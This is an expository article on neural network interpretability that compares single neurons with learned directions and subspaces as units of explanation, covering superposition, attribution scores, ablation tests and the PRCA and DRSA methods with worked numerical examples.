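# Explaining neural networks by feature subspaces instead of single neurons, and how faithfully dashboards show them

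## Neurons, directions and subspaces as units of explanation

A neural network computes its output in a series of layers. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another, using weights learned in training rather than set by a programmer. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the intermediate numbers represent and how they lead to the output. To explain a single prediction, such as why a language model continued "The parents" with "are" and not "is", a researcher has to name a part of the network's interior and state how much it contributed.

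Early work mostly assigned meanings to single neurons. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) links this practice to the "neuron doctrine" of neuroscience, the view that the individual neuron is the basic unit of the nervous system. But many artificial neurons turned out to respond to several kinds of input, and researchers began to explain predictions using groups of neurons, weighted combinations of neurons and larger subspaces.

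### Where the neurons sit

A layer's activations are the numbers it produces on one input. For example, a layer with three neurons might produce 5, 4 and 2. The vector (5, 4, 2) is a point in a three-dimensional space called the layer's activation space. Each neuron corresponds to one axis of this space, and its activation is the coordinate along that axis.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each token, which it updates block by block. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the update as

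r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

Here r(i) is the vector after block i. a(i) comes from the block's attention part, which moves information between tokens, and m(i) comes from its MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on each token separately. The running sum r is the residual stream, which every part of the model reads from and adds its result to.

The MLP neurons lie off this main path. The MLP multiplies the residual vector by a weight matrix, applies a fixed nonlinear function to each resulting number separately, and multiplies by another matrix to return to the residual stream's width. The neurons are the numbers just before that last multiplication. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) lists Llama, Gemma and OLMo as models with gated activation functions. In these models, each neuron computes two weighted sums of the residual vector's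 entries, applies the nonlinearity to one, and multiplies the result by the other, so its activation can be clearly negative as well as positive.

### Four kinds of unit

*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) surveys the units that researchers have used to explain model behaviour. Four of these units can be illustrated with the three-neuron layer above. The table uses neuron activations of (5, 4, 2) and two perpendicular directions of length 1, d = (2/3, 1/3, 2/3) and e = (1/3, 2/3, −2/3), neither aligned with a single neuron.

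| Unit | Example | Shape in activation space | Reading at (5, 4, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single neuron | neuron 1 | a line along one axis | 5 |
| Neuron group | neurons 1 and 2 | a plane containing two axes | (5, 4) |
| Direction | d | a slanted line | 6 |
| Multi-dimensional subspace | all combinations of d and e | a slanted plane | (6, 3) |

The activation along a direction is the sum of each neuron's activation multiplied by the direction's weight on that neuron. With activations of 5, 4 and 2 and weights of 2/3, 1/3 and 2/3, this is 5 × 2/3 + 4 × 1/3 + 2 × 2/3 = 6. A single neuron is a direction with all its weight on one axis, and also a group with one member. Groups and directions are both special cases of subspaces.

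More general units are harder to search for. A computer can test a layer's n neurons one by one, but the layer has 2ⁿ possible groups of neurons, too many to try in any real model, and infinitely many directions. Researchers usually find directions by training an additional model, such as a classifier or a sparse autoencoder (a second network that rewrites activations as sums of a few learned directions). Mueller and colleagues point out that the weights defining such a direction are not part of the original model, and that training them can introduce errors.

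Some properties may need more than one dimension. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Engels and colleagues, who found days of the week and months of the year arranged in circles within two-dimensional subspaces. A circle cannot fit in one dimension. When they replaced the activations in these subspaces, the model's answers changed on two tasks. Whether the circles are two-dimensional features is still disputed, because several correlated one-dimensional features squeezed into a layer can also produce a circle.

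### Why some axes are special

The point (5, 4, 2) is also 6 steps along d plus 3 steps along e. Geometry alone gives no reason to prefer one description, but the architecture can. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls a basis privileged when something in the architecture makes the coordinate axes special, most often a nonlinear function that acts on each coordinate separately.

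ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, so it maps (1, −1) to (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees first gives about (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Rotating the neurons of such a layer therefore changes what the network computes. Training can favor aligning a property with a neuron, because the nonlinearity can then act on that property alone, but often the two are not aligned.

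No activation function acts separately on each coordinate of the residual stream. Every component reads from the stream and writes to it through a full weight matrix. One could rotate the whole stream, rotate those matrices to match, and get a model with different coordinates but identical outputs. By this argument, coordinate 700 of the residual stream is no more likely to be meaningful than a random direction.

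The residual axes of trained models are not quite arbitrary. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, studied a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 residual coordinates, and found 20 to 60 coordinates with extreme values in a typical layer. They also measured kurtosis, which describes how heavy a distribution's tails are and should be 3 if the axes are arbitrary. It was far higher, and fell to almost exactly 3 when they rotated the activations at random. Models they trained with random rotations built in performed just as well, so the special axes seem to be a by-product of training. They ruled out two other causes and tentatively attributed the effect to Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales its updates coordinate by coordinate. A follow-up post on the forum LessWrong, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*,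 makes the same claim without the hedge. These findings do not show that coordinates with unusually large values have interpretable meanings.

Papers differ in what they call a "neuron". Mueller and colleagues use the word for any coordinate of any layer's output, while "Toy Models of Superposition" reserves it for axes in a privileged basis, such as the hidden units of an MLP. The narrower use is safer because it makes sense to expect a coordinate to stand for something only in a privileged basis.

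### Features, polysemanticity and superposition

A unit might stand for a feature, a term with no settled definition. Elhage and colleagues consider three: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They prefer the last but admit that it is slightly circular. For explaining predictions, a workable definition is a property of the input that the model represents and uses. The definition includes use because researchers can often read a property out of a layer even when nothing later in the model depends on it.

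A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated features. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018), in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, give "cat" and "car" as an example of features mixed in this way in the image classifier GoogLeNet. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the observation of such neurons in machine learning back to a 2016 paper on "multifaceted" neurons. In large language models, few neurons seem to have a single clear meaning.

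One possible explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, in directions that are nearly but not exactly at right angles. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, in which one number stores two features. Each feature is 0 or 1, and the number is the first minus the second. A decoder that reads a positive number as the first feature and a negative number as the second makes a mistake only when both are present and cancel out. If each feature occurs independently on 5% of inputs, that happens on 0.25% of them. The decoder has to be nonlinear to work this well, because the best linear decoder accounts for only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are.

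Small networks learn such arrangements on their own. In the 2022 toy-model experiments, a network had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, it stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% absence, it stored all five as a pentagon.

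If a layer has many more features than neurons, the average neuron must respond to more than one of them, as Gurnee and colleagues (2023) observe in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. But a neuron can also respond to several features without superposition, as the three-neuron layer shows. Suppose that d carries "the subject is plural" and e carries "the style is informal". These two directions are at right angles in a three-dimensional space, so one can read each feature back without error, and there is no superposition. Still, neuron 1 has a weight of 2/3 for the plural feature and 1/3 for the informal one, so it responds to both. Shi and colleagues make the same point with two features and a rotation of 45 degrees.

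Neurons can also become polysemantic by chance. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2024) shows that random starting weights can assign two features to one neuron, and that training can then strengthen the overlap even when there are enough neurons to represent each feature separately. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) found that part of the apparent mixing comes from vocabulary. A neuron that fires in contexts about lenders and about riversides may simply be responding to the word "bank". In models from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, neurons overlapped more for the same word with different meanings than for different words with the same meaning.

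According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model. The answer affects what researchers should look for, because a layer needs more directions than it has neurons if its features are in superposition, but not if they are merely rotated away from the neurons. With superposition, methods that return at most one direction per dimension will miss some features.

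### Scoring a unit and testing the score

An attribution score is a number for how much a unit contributed to a given output. Let the three-neuron layer be at (5, 4, 2) on the input "The parents", and let the model's preference for "are" over "is" be

2 × neuron 1 − neuron 2 + 3 × neuron 3 = 12

Olah and colleagues scored each neuron by multiplying its activation by the rate at which the output changes with that activation. This gives the neurons scores of 10, −4 and 6. The same method works for directions, and gives 18 for d and −6 for e.

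Both sets of scores add up to 12, the output being explained. This property is called conservation, or completeness in some papers, though "completeness" is also the name of an unrelated measure for circuits. The two sets can still be read as different explanations of the same prediction: either three moderate contributions, or a large increase from the plural feature and a smaller decrease from informal style. Conservation isn't enough to choose between them, because scores of 4, 4 and 4 would also add up to 12 but would describe the calculation badly.

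Conservation also fails easily when units interact. If the output were neuron 1 times neuron 3, or 5 × 2 = 10, the simple recipe would give each neuron a score of 10, for a total of 20. Arora and colleagues halve the rate of change at every multiplication, so each neuron gets 5 and the total is 10.

Ablation tests a unit by removing it. Setting neuron 1 to zero in the additive example lowers the output from 12 to 2, a drop of 10, which agrees with its score. Researchers often substitute the unit's average instead, because the rest of the model may rarely receive a zero from that unit. If neuron 1 averages 4 over a set of texts, this mean ablation lowers the output only to 10. Activation patching substitutes the unit's value on another input. If neuron 1 has a value of 1 on "The parent", patching in that value lowers the preference for "are" to 4. In each case, the effect is the output with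 the unit's natural value minus the output with the substitute, so a reported effect is hard to interpret without knowing the substitute.

Scores and ablations can disagree even when both are calculated correctly. In the multiplicative example, each neuron has a conserved score of 5, but zeroing either one reduces the output from 10 to 0. They differ because the score splits the product between the two neurons, while the ablation measures how much output is lost when one of them is removed.

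Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model computes, and researchers test it mainly with interventions like these. For a circuit, a small set of connected units said to produce a behaviour, faithfulness has a narrower meaning, the share of the behaviour that remains after ablating everything else. If the proposed circuit in the additive example were neuron 1 alone, zeroing the other two neurons would leave 10 out of 12, a faithfulness of about 83%.

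### Faithful to the model, and faithful to the unit

People usually inspect a unit through a dashboard rather than by reading its weights. A dashboard is a page that summarises one unit by the inputs that activate it most, statistics of its activations, its effect on outputs and a short written label. This adds another place where an explanation can go wrong. Writing about their own interfaces in 2018, Olah and colleagues separately questioned whether neurons have a consistent meaning that the pictures show accurately and whether attribution methods can be trusted at all.

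Researchers can use ablation, patching and similar tests to check whether a unit and its score are faithful to the model. To check whether a display is faithful to the unit, they need to compare the page with the unit's behaviour over the full range of inputs. An explanation can pass either test and fail the other. For example, a researcher might train a classifier to find a direction for French text and build a page that describes exactly when the direction is active, but then find that removing the direction changes none of the model's outputs. Or a neuron might have a large and well-tested effect on the output while its page shows only the ten strongest examples, all of them cats, and leaves out the cars that activate it more weakly.

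## What single-neuron importance scores miss

A correct score for a single neuron can still give a misleading picture of a prediction. Researchers give four main reasons: neurons can cancel each other out, they can compensate for each other, their axes may have no special meaning, and a layer may store more features than it has neurons. These problems need different remedies, and one of the four arguments has held up badly.

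### Neurons that cancel

Suppose a layer of four neurons has activations (2, 2, 1, 0) on some input. The model response is (3, −2.5, 1, 4), where each number is the rate at which the output rises with that neuron's activation. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry gives importance scores of 6, −5, 1 and 0. A reader would conclude that neuron 1 strongly supports the output and neuron 2 strongly opposes it.

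Now suppose that neurons 1 and 2 have equal activations on every input. Their two large contributions then always occur together and add up to 1, no more than neuron 3 contributes. Ablation does not reveal this. Zeroing neuron 1 alone lowers the output by 6, matching its score, but puts the model in a state that no real input produces. If the two activations were equal on this input only by coincidence, the separate scores would be useful, because another input might activate neuron 1 alone. Whether the separate scores are useful therefore depends on how the neurons behave over many inputs, which the scores for one prediction do not show.

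For whole neurons, the group's score is just the sum of the individual scores. Grouping spares the reader two large and distracting numbers, but it adds no information. Rotated directions do add something. Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, score a subspace by

R = (Uᵀa) · (Uᵀc)

Here a is the list of activations, c is the model response, and the columns of U are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace. One direction in the example weights neurons 1 and 2 equally, at 1/√2 each. The activation along it is 2.83 and the response is 0.35, so its score is 1. A second direction measures the difference between the two neurons. The model would respond strongly to a difference, at a rate of 3.89, but the activation is 0, so the score is 0. The single-neuron scores of 6 and −5 are replaced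 by direction scores of 1 and 0, with the same total.

Neurons in real networks often vary together. *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions that capture the most variation, to the image classifier AlexNet. In its first fully connected layer, 42 of these directions accounted for 80% of the variance in activations. It took 2,782 single neurons to account for the same share. PCA never needs more directions than neurons, because it maximises captured variance, but the gap would be small if the neurons varied independently. For the effects of correlated neurons to cancel, the model must also respond to those neurons in opposite ways, which these figures do not measure.

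### Neurons that back each other up

Suppose a network's output is the larger of two neurons' activations, and both activations are 5. Zeroing either neuron leaves the output at 5, but zeroing both reduces it to 0. A researcher who zeroed one neuron at a time would conclude that neither mattered.

Attribution scores can fail in the same way. *Revealing the Parametric Knowledge of Language Models* (Yu, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) uses a common score called integrated gradients, which multiplies a neuron's activation by the output's average rate of change as that activation is scaled from zero to its actual value. With the second neuron held at 5, raising the first from 0 to 5 never changes the maximum, so the first neuron scores 0, and so does the second by the same reasoning. Raising both together takes the output from 0 to 5, so the pair's score is not the sum of the individual scores.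 In this case, grouping whole neurons does add information.

Ablation and patching count something as a cause only if the effect would not have happened without it. When either of two causes is sufficient for an effect, the effect would still happen if one were absent, so these methods systematically miss both. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) calls this problem overdetermination.

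Another remedy is to start with both neurons at zero and restore one of them. The output then rises from 0 to 5, so the test detects each neuron separately. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) generalizes this point by describing circuits in terms of OR gates, where one input is enough, AND gates, which need every input, and ADDER gates, where the inputs add up. Disrupting parts of a working model and restoring parts of a disrupted one can both recover complete ADDER gates, but of the two methods, only disrupting can recover complete AND gates and only restoring can recover complete OR gates. For instance, if the output were the smaller of the two neurons' values, restoring only one neuron would leave the output at 0. A researcher who doesn't know the gate in advance needs both tests, or tests on sets of neurons.

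It is harder to say how common such backup is in trained models. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned three small language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, check facts and answer questions. For each prediction, they zeroed the 100 MLP neurons with the highest scores. In Pythia-410m, more than 99.8% of predictions stayed the same on every task. The effect was largest on fact-checking, where about 68% stayed the same in OPT-125m and 69% in BLOOM-560m. When the researchers kept only one MLP neuron active, 65% to 89% of predictions still stayed the same, and a random neuron did about as well as the top-scoring one. The models hardly needed their MLP neurons for many of these predictions, which is a simpler explanation than backup neurons for why so many didn't change.

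*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tested sets of neurons more directly, using questions that require an intermediate step. For example, the answer to one question about *The Lion King* is "Scar", but reaching it involves first identifying Simba. Yavuz selected 12 neurons for each question. For this one, replacing their activations with those from the simpler question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" made the model prefer "Simba" to "Scar". Across three models, the same method flipped the preference on 28 of 32 questions, while replacing the activations of random neurons never did.

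Yavuz then measured all 4,096 subsets of each group. Among the questions where the full group flipped the preference, two subsets with no neuron in common could each flip it on 3 of 10 in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B. Naming one of these subsets as the cause would leave out another that also works. Such alternatives were more common when the model was less confident, though Yavuz chose the confidence cut-off after seeing some of the results.

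Still, the neurons seldom behaved like the two in the maximum example. Adding up their individual effects predicted the effects of subsets fairly well, and only 22 of 2,112 pairs showed a clear interaction. These results may understate how often neurons interact, because Yavuz chose the 12 neurons by their individual effects and by estimates based on rates of change, and both criteria can miss neurons that fully back each other up.

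### Are the neuron axes arbitrary?

If a neuron is no more meaningful than any other direction in its layer, its importance score describes an arbitrary mixture of features. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported evidence for this view in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Researchers had been interpreting neurons by looking at the images that activated them most, and Szegedy and colleagues did the same for random directions. In a classifier of handwritten digits, the top images for one neuron shared a diagonal stroke, while those for a random direction shared a loop at the lower left. They found a similar result with photographs in AlexNet. They concluded that individual neurons were no better than random directions for inspecting a layer.

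They had judged the images by eye and looked only at the strongest examples. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, tested the claim over a whole dataset, using images with labels for 1,197 concepts, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each unit, they took the image regions where its activation was in the top 0.5% and compared these with the regions labelled with a concept such as "head" or "wheel". They divided the area of overlap by the combined area, and counted the unit as a detector for that concept if the result exceeded 0.04. When they randomly rotated the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%.

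The rotation destroyed no information, since the next layer could undo it. When Zhou and colleagues retrained the later layers on rotated activations, accuracy was 51.7%, compared with 51.9% without the rotation. They also found a likely reason for the 2013 result. The top images for one rotated direction seemed to show heads very consistently, but over the whole dataset that direction matched heads less well than the best single unit did.

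The axes of this layer are therefore not arbitrary, and the 2013 argument against neurons fails there. But neurons that are easier to interpret than random directions may still be harder to interpret than well-chosen ones. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) compares neurons with learned directions in two image classifiers, using judgments from 481 people. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron or direction and nine contrasting images, then chose which of two new images belonged with the first set. With a control for obvious differences in subject matter, they were right 85.1% of the time for learned directions and 76.2% for neurons in ResNet50. In VGG16, the figures were 81.5% and 77.1%. Guessing would give 50%. The learned directions influenced the models' outputs at least as much as the neurons did. Participants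 saw only strong activations, so like the 2013 experiment, this one does not show whether a neuron or direction keeps its meaning when it is weakly active.

### Why superposition pays

The toy-model experiments of 2022, in which small networks stored five features in two dimensions, also help to explain why networks use superposition. Elhage and colleagues generated inputs x made of known features. Each feature was 0 with probability S, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network had to compress these inputs and reconstruct them:

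h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The compressed vector h has fewer entries than x, and training reduces the squared error on each feature, weighted by the feature's importance.

In the example from Shi and colleagues, two features share one dimension, whose value h is the first feature minus the second. ReLU then recovers either feature exactly when it occurs alone. When both occur, as when x is (0.8, 0.6), h is 0.2 and the reconstruction is (0.2, 0), which is wrong for both features. Without ReLU, the network would never benefit from storing more features than it has dimensions.

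Whether two features should share a dimension depends on how often they occur together. Suppose each is present independently with probability p = 1 − S, and both are equally important. Sharing gives an average squared error of p²/3, while storing one feature perfectly and always guessing the average value of the other gives p/3 − p²/4. Sharing is worse when both features are always present (0.33 against 0.08), but its error is about nine times smaller when each is present 10% of the time (0.003 against 0.031). The networks that Elhage and colleagues trained switched abruptly between ignoring a feature, having it share a dimension and giving it a dimension of its own.

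No operation in this network acts on each entry of h separately, so it has no neurons in the strict sense. The researchers therefore added a ReLU to the hidden layer. When features were common, each neuron represented one of them. As features became rarer, more neurons became polysemantic, and some networks contained both single-feature and polysemantic neurons.

That extra ReLU doesn't help with reconstruction, so Elhage and colleagues also trained networks to compute the absolute value of each feature. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), computing this exactly takes two neurons per feature, so 40 neurons can handle 20 features. Given 100 sufficiently sparse features, networks with 40 neurons represented more than 40 of them. Many of these neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for others, so their strongest activations would appear to have a single meaning, while their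 weaker activations mixed several features.

When a neuron responds to several features, a score of 5 does not show which feature was responsible. Grouping the neuron with others does not separate the features, and neither does a rotation, because a layer with 40 neurons has room for only 40 perpendicular directions. The remedy is a dictionary with more directions than neurons. These directions cannot all be perpendicular, so the scores from Chormai and colleagues' formula may no longer add up to the output.

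Perpendicular directions may still be enough for a narrow set of inputs. When Elhage and colleagues gave a network two sets of features, with features in the same set tending to occur together, the network stored the features within each set in nearly perpendicular directions. If large models do the same, a rotation could separate the features behind one kind of prediction, though not all the features in the model.

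The experiments show that superposition occurs when the inputs consist of sparse features and training rewards the network for recovering them. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition and polysemantic neurons to carry over to real networks, but were much less sure that the geometric arrangements of features would. In a 2026 essay that Yavuz discusses, the company Goodfire disputes the premise that single neurons are a poor unit of explanation, arguing that many MLP neurons are already interpretable.

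### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Polysemantic neurons do not prove that a layer is in superposition, as the plural and informal directions in the three-neuron layer showed. Sometimes the calculation itself favors features that are out of line with the neurons. A network of ReLU neurons can multiply two numbers by approximating the squares in

xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4

The neurons then respond to both x and y, even though they have only two features to represent. A rotation is the right fix here.

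A network may also represent a feature nonlinearly, so that no single direction corresponds to it. "Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens" reports that scaling the activations in one layer of an image classifier changed what later layers recognised, although the activations' direction stayed the same. A subspace of several dimensions can contain such a feature, but a researcher still has to work out what the different regions of that subspace mean.

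In the extreme case, there are no separate features to find. Four on-off neurons can give each of 16 unrelated items its own binary code, with each neuron active for eight of them. Only the full pattern identifies an item, so an explanation has to treat the group as a whole. Known examples come mostly from proofs about how much a network can memorise, and many need weights so extreme that ordinary training is unlikely to produce them.

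### Choosing a subspace

These arguments give reasons to look beyond single neurons, but they do not show that any particular learned subspace is the right one. Conservation cannot identify the right subspaces, because Chormai and colleagues prove that it holds for any set of perpendicular subspaces that together fill the layer. In the four-neuron example, rotating the axes of neurons 3 and 4 by 45 degrees changes their scores from 1 and 0 to 2.5 and −1.5. The total is still 1, but the negative score now cancels part of the positive one.

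Some learned directions do worse than neurons. Chormai and colleagues reduced a layer of an image classifier to one direction, used it to rank image patches by relevance, and removed the patches in that order. A lower score means the model's output fell faster, so the ranking was better. In NFNet-F0, the first PCA direction scored 6.64, compared with 5.46 for a random direction and 4.55 for the most relevant single channel (the convolutional counterpart of a neuron). PCA finds the directions in which activations are largest, whether or not the model uses them. In the other five settings, PCA did beat random directions.

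A large causal effect also doesn't show that a neuron carries information about the answer. In a separate experiment on the model Qwen3-0.6B, Yavuz selected 12 neurons that seemed to help it name capital cities. Zeroing them cut the correct answer's lead over the alternative by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The result held for rephrased questions and for new ones. But giving the neurons their values from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because their activations were nearly the same on every question. Yavuz found no sign that they carried any information about which city was correct.

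## Subspaces chosen for their relevance to a prediction

Chormai and colleagues rank directions by their contribution to the model's output, which PCA does not take into account. They developed two methods for image classifiers. Principal relevant component analysis (PRCA) finds a small subspace that contains as much evidence for a class as possible. Disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA) divides a whole layer into several subspaces, each containing a different part of the evidence.

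They tested both methods on convolutional networks, where each layer has a grid of positions with one activation per channel at each position. In this section, the vector a is the list of channel activations at one position. It has 512 entries in the layer that Chormai and colleagues studied most, which is in the image classifier VGG16.

### A rotation that leaves the output alone

To score subspaces, they insert a "virtual layer" into the network. It rotates the activations into new coordinates and immediately rotates them back:

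a′ = U₁U₁ᵀa + U₂U₂ᵀa + … + U_K U_Kᵀa = a

As before, the columns of U_k span subspace k. They are perpendicular to the columns of every other matrix, and the columns of all the matrices together span the layer's activation space. Since a′ equals a, the network's output doesn't change. Between the two rotations, the coordinates U_kᵀa describe only the part of the activations in subspace k, so an attribution method can score them as it would a group of neurons.

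This gives the subspace score from the previous section:

R_k = (U_kᵀa) · (U_kᵀc)

The context vector c is the model response, and each entry is a neuron's attribution score divided by its activation. If the attribution method multiplies activations by rates of change, c is the list of those rates. Most of the experiments use layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with the output and passes it backward through the network, dividing each neuron's score among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. A common version of LRP gives positive weights extra influence, so the entries of c are no longer exact rates of change.

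The proof of conservation takes one line. Adding up the scores of all the subspaces gives

aᵀ(U₁U₁ᵀ + … + U_K U_Kᵀ)c = aᵀc

The sum in brackets is the identity matrix, because rotating a vector and rotating it back leaves it unchanged. The expression therefore reduces to aᵀc, the sum of the single-neuron scores.

The researchers then attribute each subspace's score to the pixels. With LRP, they restrict the backward pass at the virtual layer to subspace k, which produces a heatmap for that subspace. At every pixel, the scores in these heatmaps add up to the ordinary LRP score. A pixel with an ordinary score of 1 might score 4 through one subspace and −3 through another.

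The guarantee is weaker for two other attribution methods, integrated gradients and Shapley values. Shapley values average a part's effect over many combinations of the other parts. Both methods are too slow to apply exactly in the two steps, so Chormai and colleagues hold c fixed while they attribute to pixels. The scores still add up to the output, but the heatmaps no longer add up to the ordinary heatmap at each pixel.

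One example used four subspaces to explain why VGG16 recognised a basketball game. The heatmaps highlighted the court, the players' clothes, their faces and the ball. These descriptions come from people looking at the heatmaps, since the method does not produce labels.

### PRCA: the direction with the most positive evidence

For a subspace with a single direction u, the score on one input is (u·a)(u·c). The same number can be written as

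½ uᵀ(acᵀ + caᵀ)u

where acᵀ is a square matrix containing the product of every activation with every response. Averaging over many inputs gives the matrix Σ = E[acᵀ + caᵀ], and PRCA looks for the direction of length 1 that maximises ½uᵀΣu. At the maximum, u must satisfy Σu = λu for some number λ. Directions with this property are the eigenvectors of Σ, and the numbers λ are its eigenvalues. The average score of an eigenvector is λ/2, so the best direction is the one with the largest eigenvalue. For a subspace with d dimensions, PRCA takes the d eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. If c were equal to a, the result would be PCA without subtracting the average activation first.

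PRCA does not solve the cancellation problem. In the earlier example, two neurons with activations of 2 and 2 and responses of 3 and −2.5 had scores of 6 and −5, which cancelled to 1. The rows of Σ are then (12, 1) and (1, −10), and its eigenvalues are about 12.05 and −10.05. The best direction scores 6.02 and leaves a score of −5.02 outside it. Its weights on the two neurons are 0.999 and 0.045, so it is almost the same as neuron 1. PRCA does not choose the direction that weights both neurons equally, because it scores only 1. More data would not help if the two neurons always had equal activations and the response stayed the same, since averaging would multiply Σ by a constant without changing its eigenvectors.

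On a single input, the highest possible score is

(a·c + |a||c|)/2

where |a| and |c| are the lengths of the two vectors. This can be large even when the total, a·c, is zero or negative. A high PRCA score therefore means that the layer contains positive evidence along that direction, and says little about how much evidence remains once the negative part is included.

The same effect occurs in trained networks. Using LRP on VGG16, Chormai and colleagues found that the whole layer contributed 11.47 on average to the output for the image's class, while one PRCA direction contributed 13.63. The other 511 dimensions must have contributed −2.16 between them. With Shapley values, one direction contributed 44.69 and the whole layer 17.22. Because a PRCA direction's score can exceed the whole layer's contribution, it is not a share of the prediction.

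### DRSA: several subspaces with separate evidence

One direction cannot show that a classifier relies on both a ball and a court. DRSA divides the layer into K perpendicular subspaces and adjusts all of them together. For subspace k on example n, it first replaces negative scores with zero:

R⁺(k, n) = max(0, (U_kᵀa_n) · (U_kᵀc_n))

It then combines these scores in two stages and maximises the result. It takes the root mean square over examples within each subspace, which favours a few high scores over many moderate ones. For example, scores of 4 and 0 give 2.83, while scores of 2 and 2 give 2. This encourages each subspace to specialise in something very important on some images.

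DRSA combines values across subspaces by averaging their square roots and squaring the result, which favors balance. For example, two subspaces with values of 2 and 2 get a combined value of 2, but values of 4 and 0 get only 1. Without this stage, nearly all the evidence could end up in one subspace.

Chormai and colleagues search for the best subspaces step by step, because no formula gives them directly. The search starts from a random rotation. Each step changes the directions slightly to raise the objective, then makes them perpendicular again. They take 5,000 steps from each of three starting points and keep the best result. The user chooses the number of subspaces and their sizes. With four subspaces in VGG16, each has 128 dimensions. Rotating the directions within a subspace doesn't change its score, so DRSA identifies the subspace as a whole, and its individual directions have no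 particular meaning.

DRSA does not resolve the cancellation either. If it divides the two-neuron example into two one-dimensional subspaces, it gives the same directions as PRCA. DRSA sets the −5.02 to zero before combining the scores, so the objective for these directions is 1.51. The objective is 0.25 for the alternative, which uses one direction for what the neurons share and one for their difference.

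The subspaces can show which features similar-looking classes share and which distinguish them. Chormai and colleagues extracted eight subspaces from the classifier NFNet-F0 using images of six kinds of butterfly. One subspace responded to white dots and was important for both the monarch and the admiral. Another responded to the monarch's orange and black wings, and a third to the admiral's orange markings. A subspace in VGG16 detected Chinese watermarks on photographs of cartons, a spurious cue that a user might want to remove.

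### Testing the heatmaps by removing patches

Chormai and colleagues compared methods by patch-flipping, which removes image patches in order of relevance. They used patches of 16 by 16 pixels and ordered them by a subspace's heatmap. They filled each gap from the surrounding pixels, ran the complete network on the altered image and recorded the output for the original class. The score is the area under the resulting curve, and lower is better.

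They ran the test on 50 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and on seven classes of scenes. For each class, they found the subspaces using 10,000 activation vectors from 500 training images, and tested them on separate images. These are some of the scores for subspaces with one dimension:

| Heatmap from | VGG16, LRP | VGG16, Shapley | NFNet-F0, LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
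| Whole layer | 5.97 | 5.30 | 3.75 |
| Random direction | 9.28 | 8.82 | 5.46 |
| Most relevant channel | 7.67 | 7.30 | 4.55 |
| First PCA direction | 7.92 | 6.07 | 6.64 |
| First PRCA direction | 5.36 | 5.75 | 3.84 |

PRCA scored best of the four one-dimensional options in all six combinations of network and attribution method. Its advantage over the most relevant channel is good evidence for using rotated directions, because both methods select for the highest relevance but only PRCA can mix channels. The comparison does favour PRCA in one way, since a PRCA direction can put a different weight on each of the layer's 512 channels instead of using just one.

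PRCA beat a harder baseline, the heatmap from the whole layer, in only two of the six combinations, and one of those differences, 4.91 against 4.98, was far smaller than the margin of error. Chormai and colleagues suggest that PRCA sometimes does better because it leaves out negative evidence that hides moderately relevant parts of the image. A safer conclusion is that a single direction can preserve most of the heatmap's information about which patches matter.

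For DRSA, they produced four heatmaps per image and removed the top patches from all of them at once:

| Heatmaps from | VGG16, LRP | VGG16, Shapley | NFNet-F0, LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layer (one heatmap) | 5.97 | 5.54 | 3.75 |
| Random subspaces | 4.07 | 2.96 | 3.39 |
| NetDissect neuron groups | 3.36 | 3.30 | not tested |
| Subspaces found from activations alone | 3.20 | 2.76 | 1.96 |
| DRSA subspaces | 2.81 | 2.52 | 1.96 |

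Random subspaces account for about 60% of DRSA's improvement over the whole layer on VGG16 with LRP. The test's design helps explain this, because it can remove up to four times as many patches in one step when the four heatmaps highlight different places than when they highlight the same ones. Spatially separate heatmaps therefore score better, whether or not the subspaces have distinct meanings. Chormai and colleagues wanted to measure this separation, reasoning that different visual patterns usually appear in different parts of an image. But a zebra's stripes and outline are in the same place, so a method that separated them perfectly would gain little.

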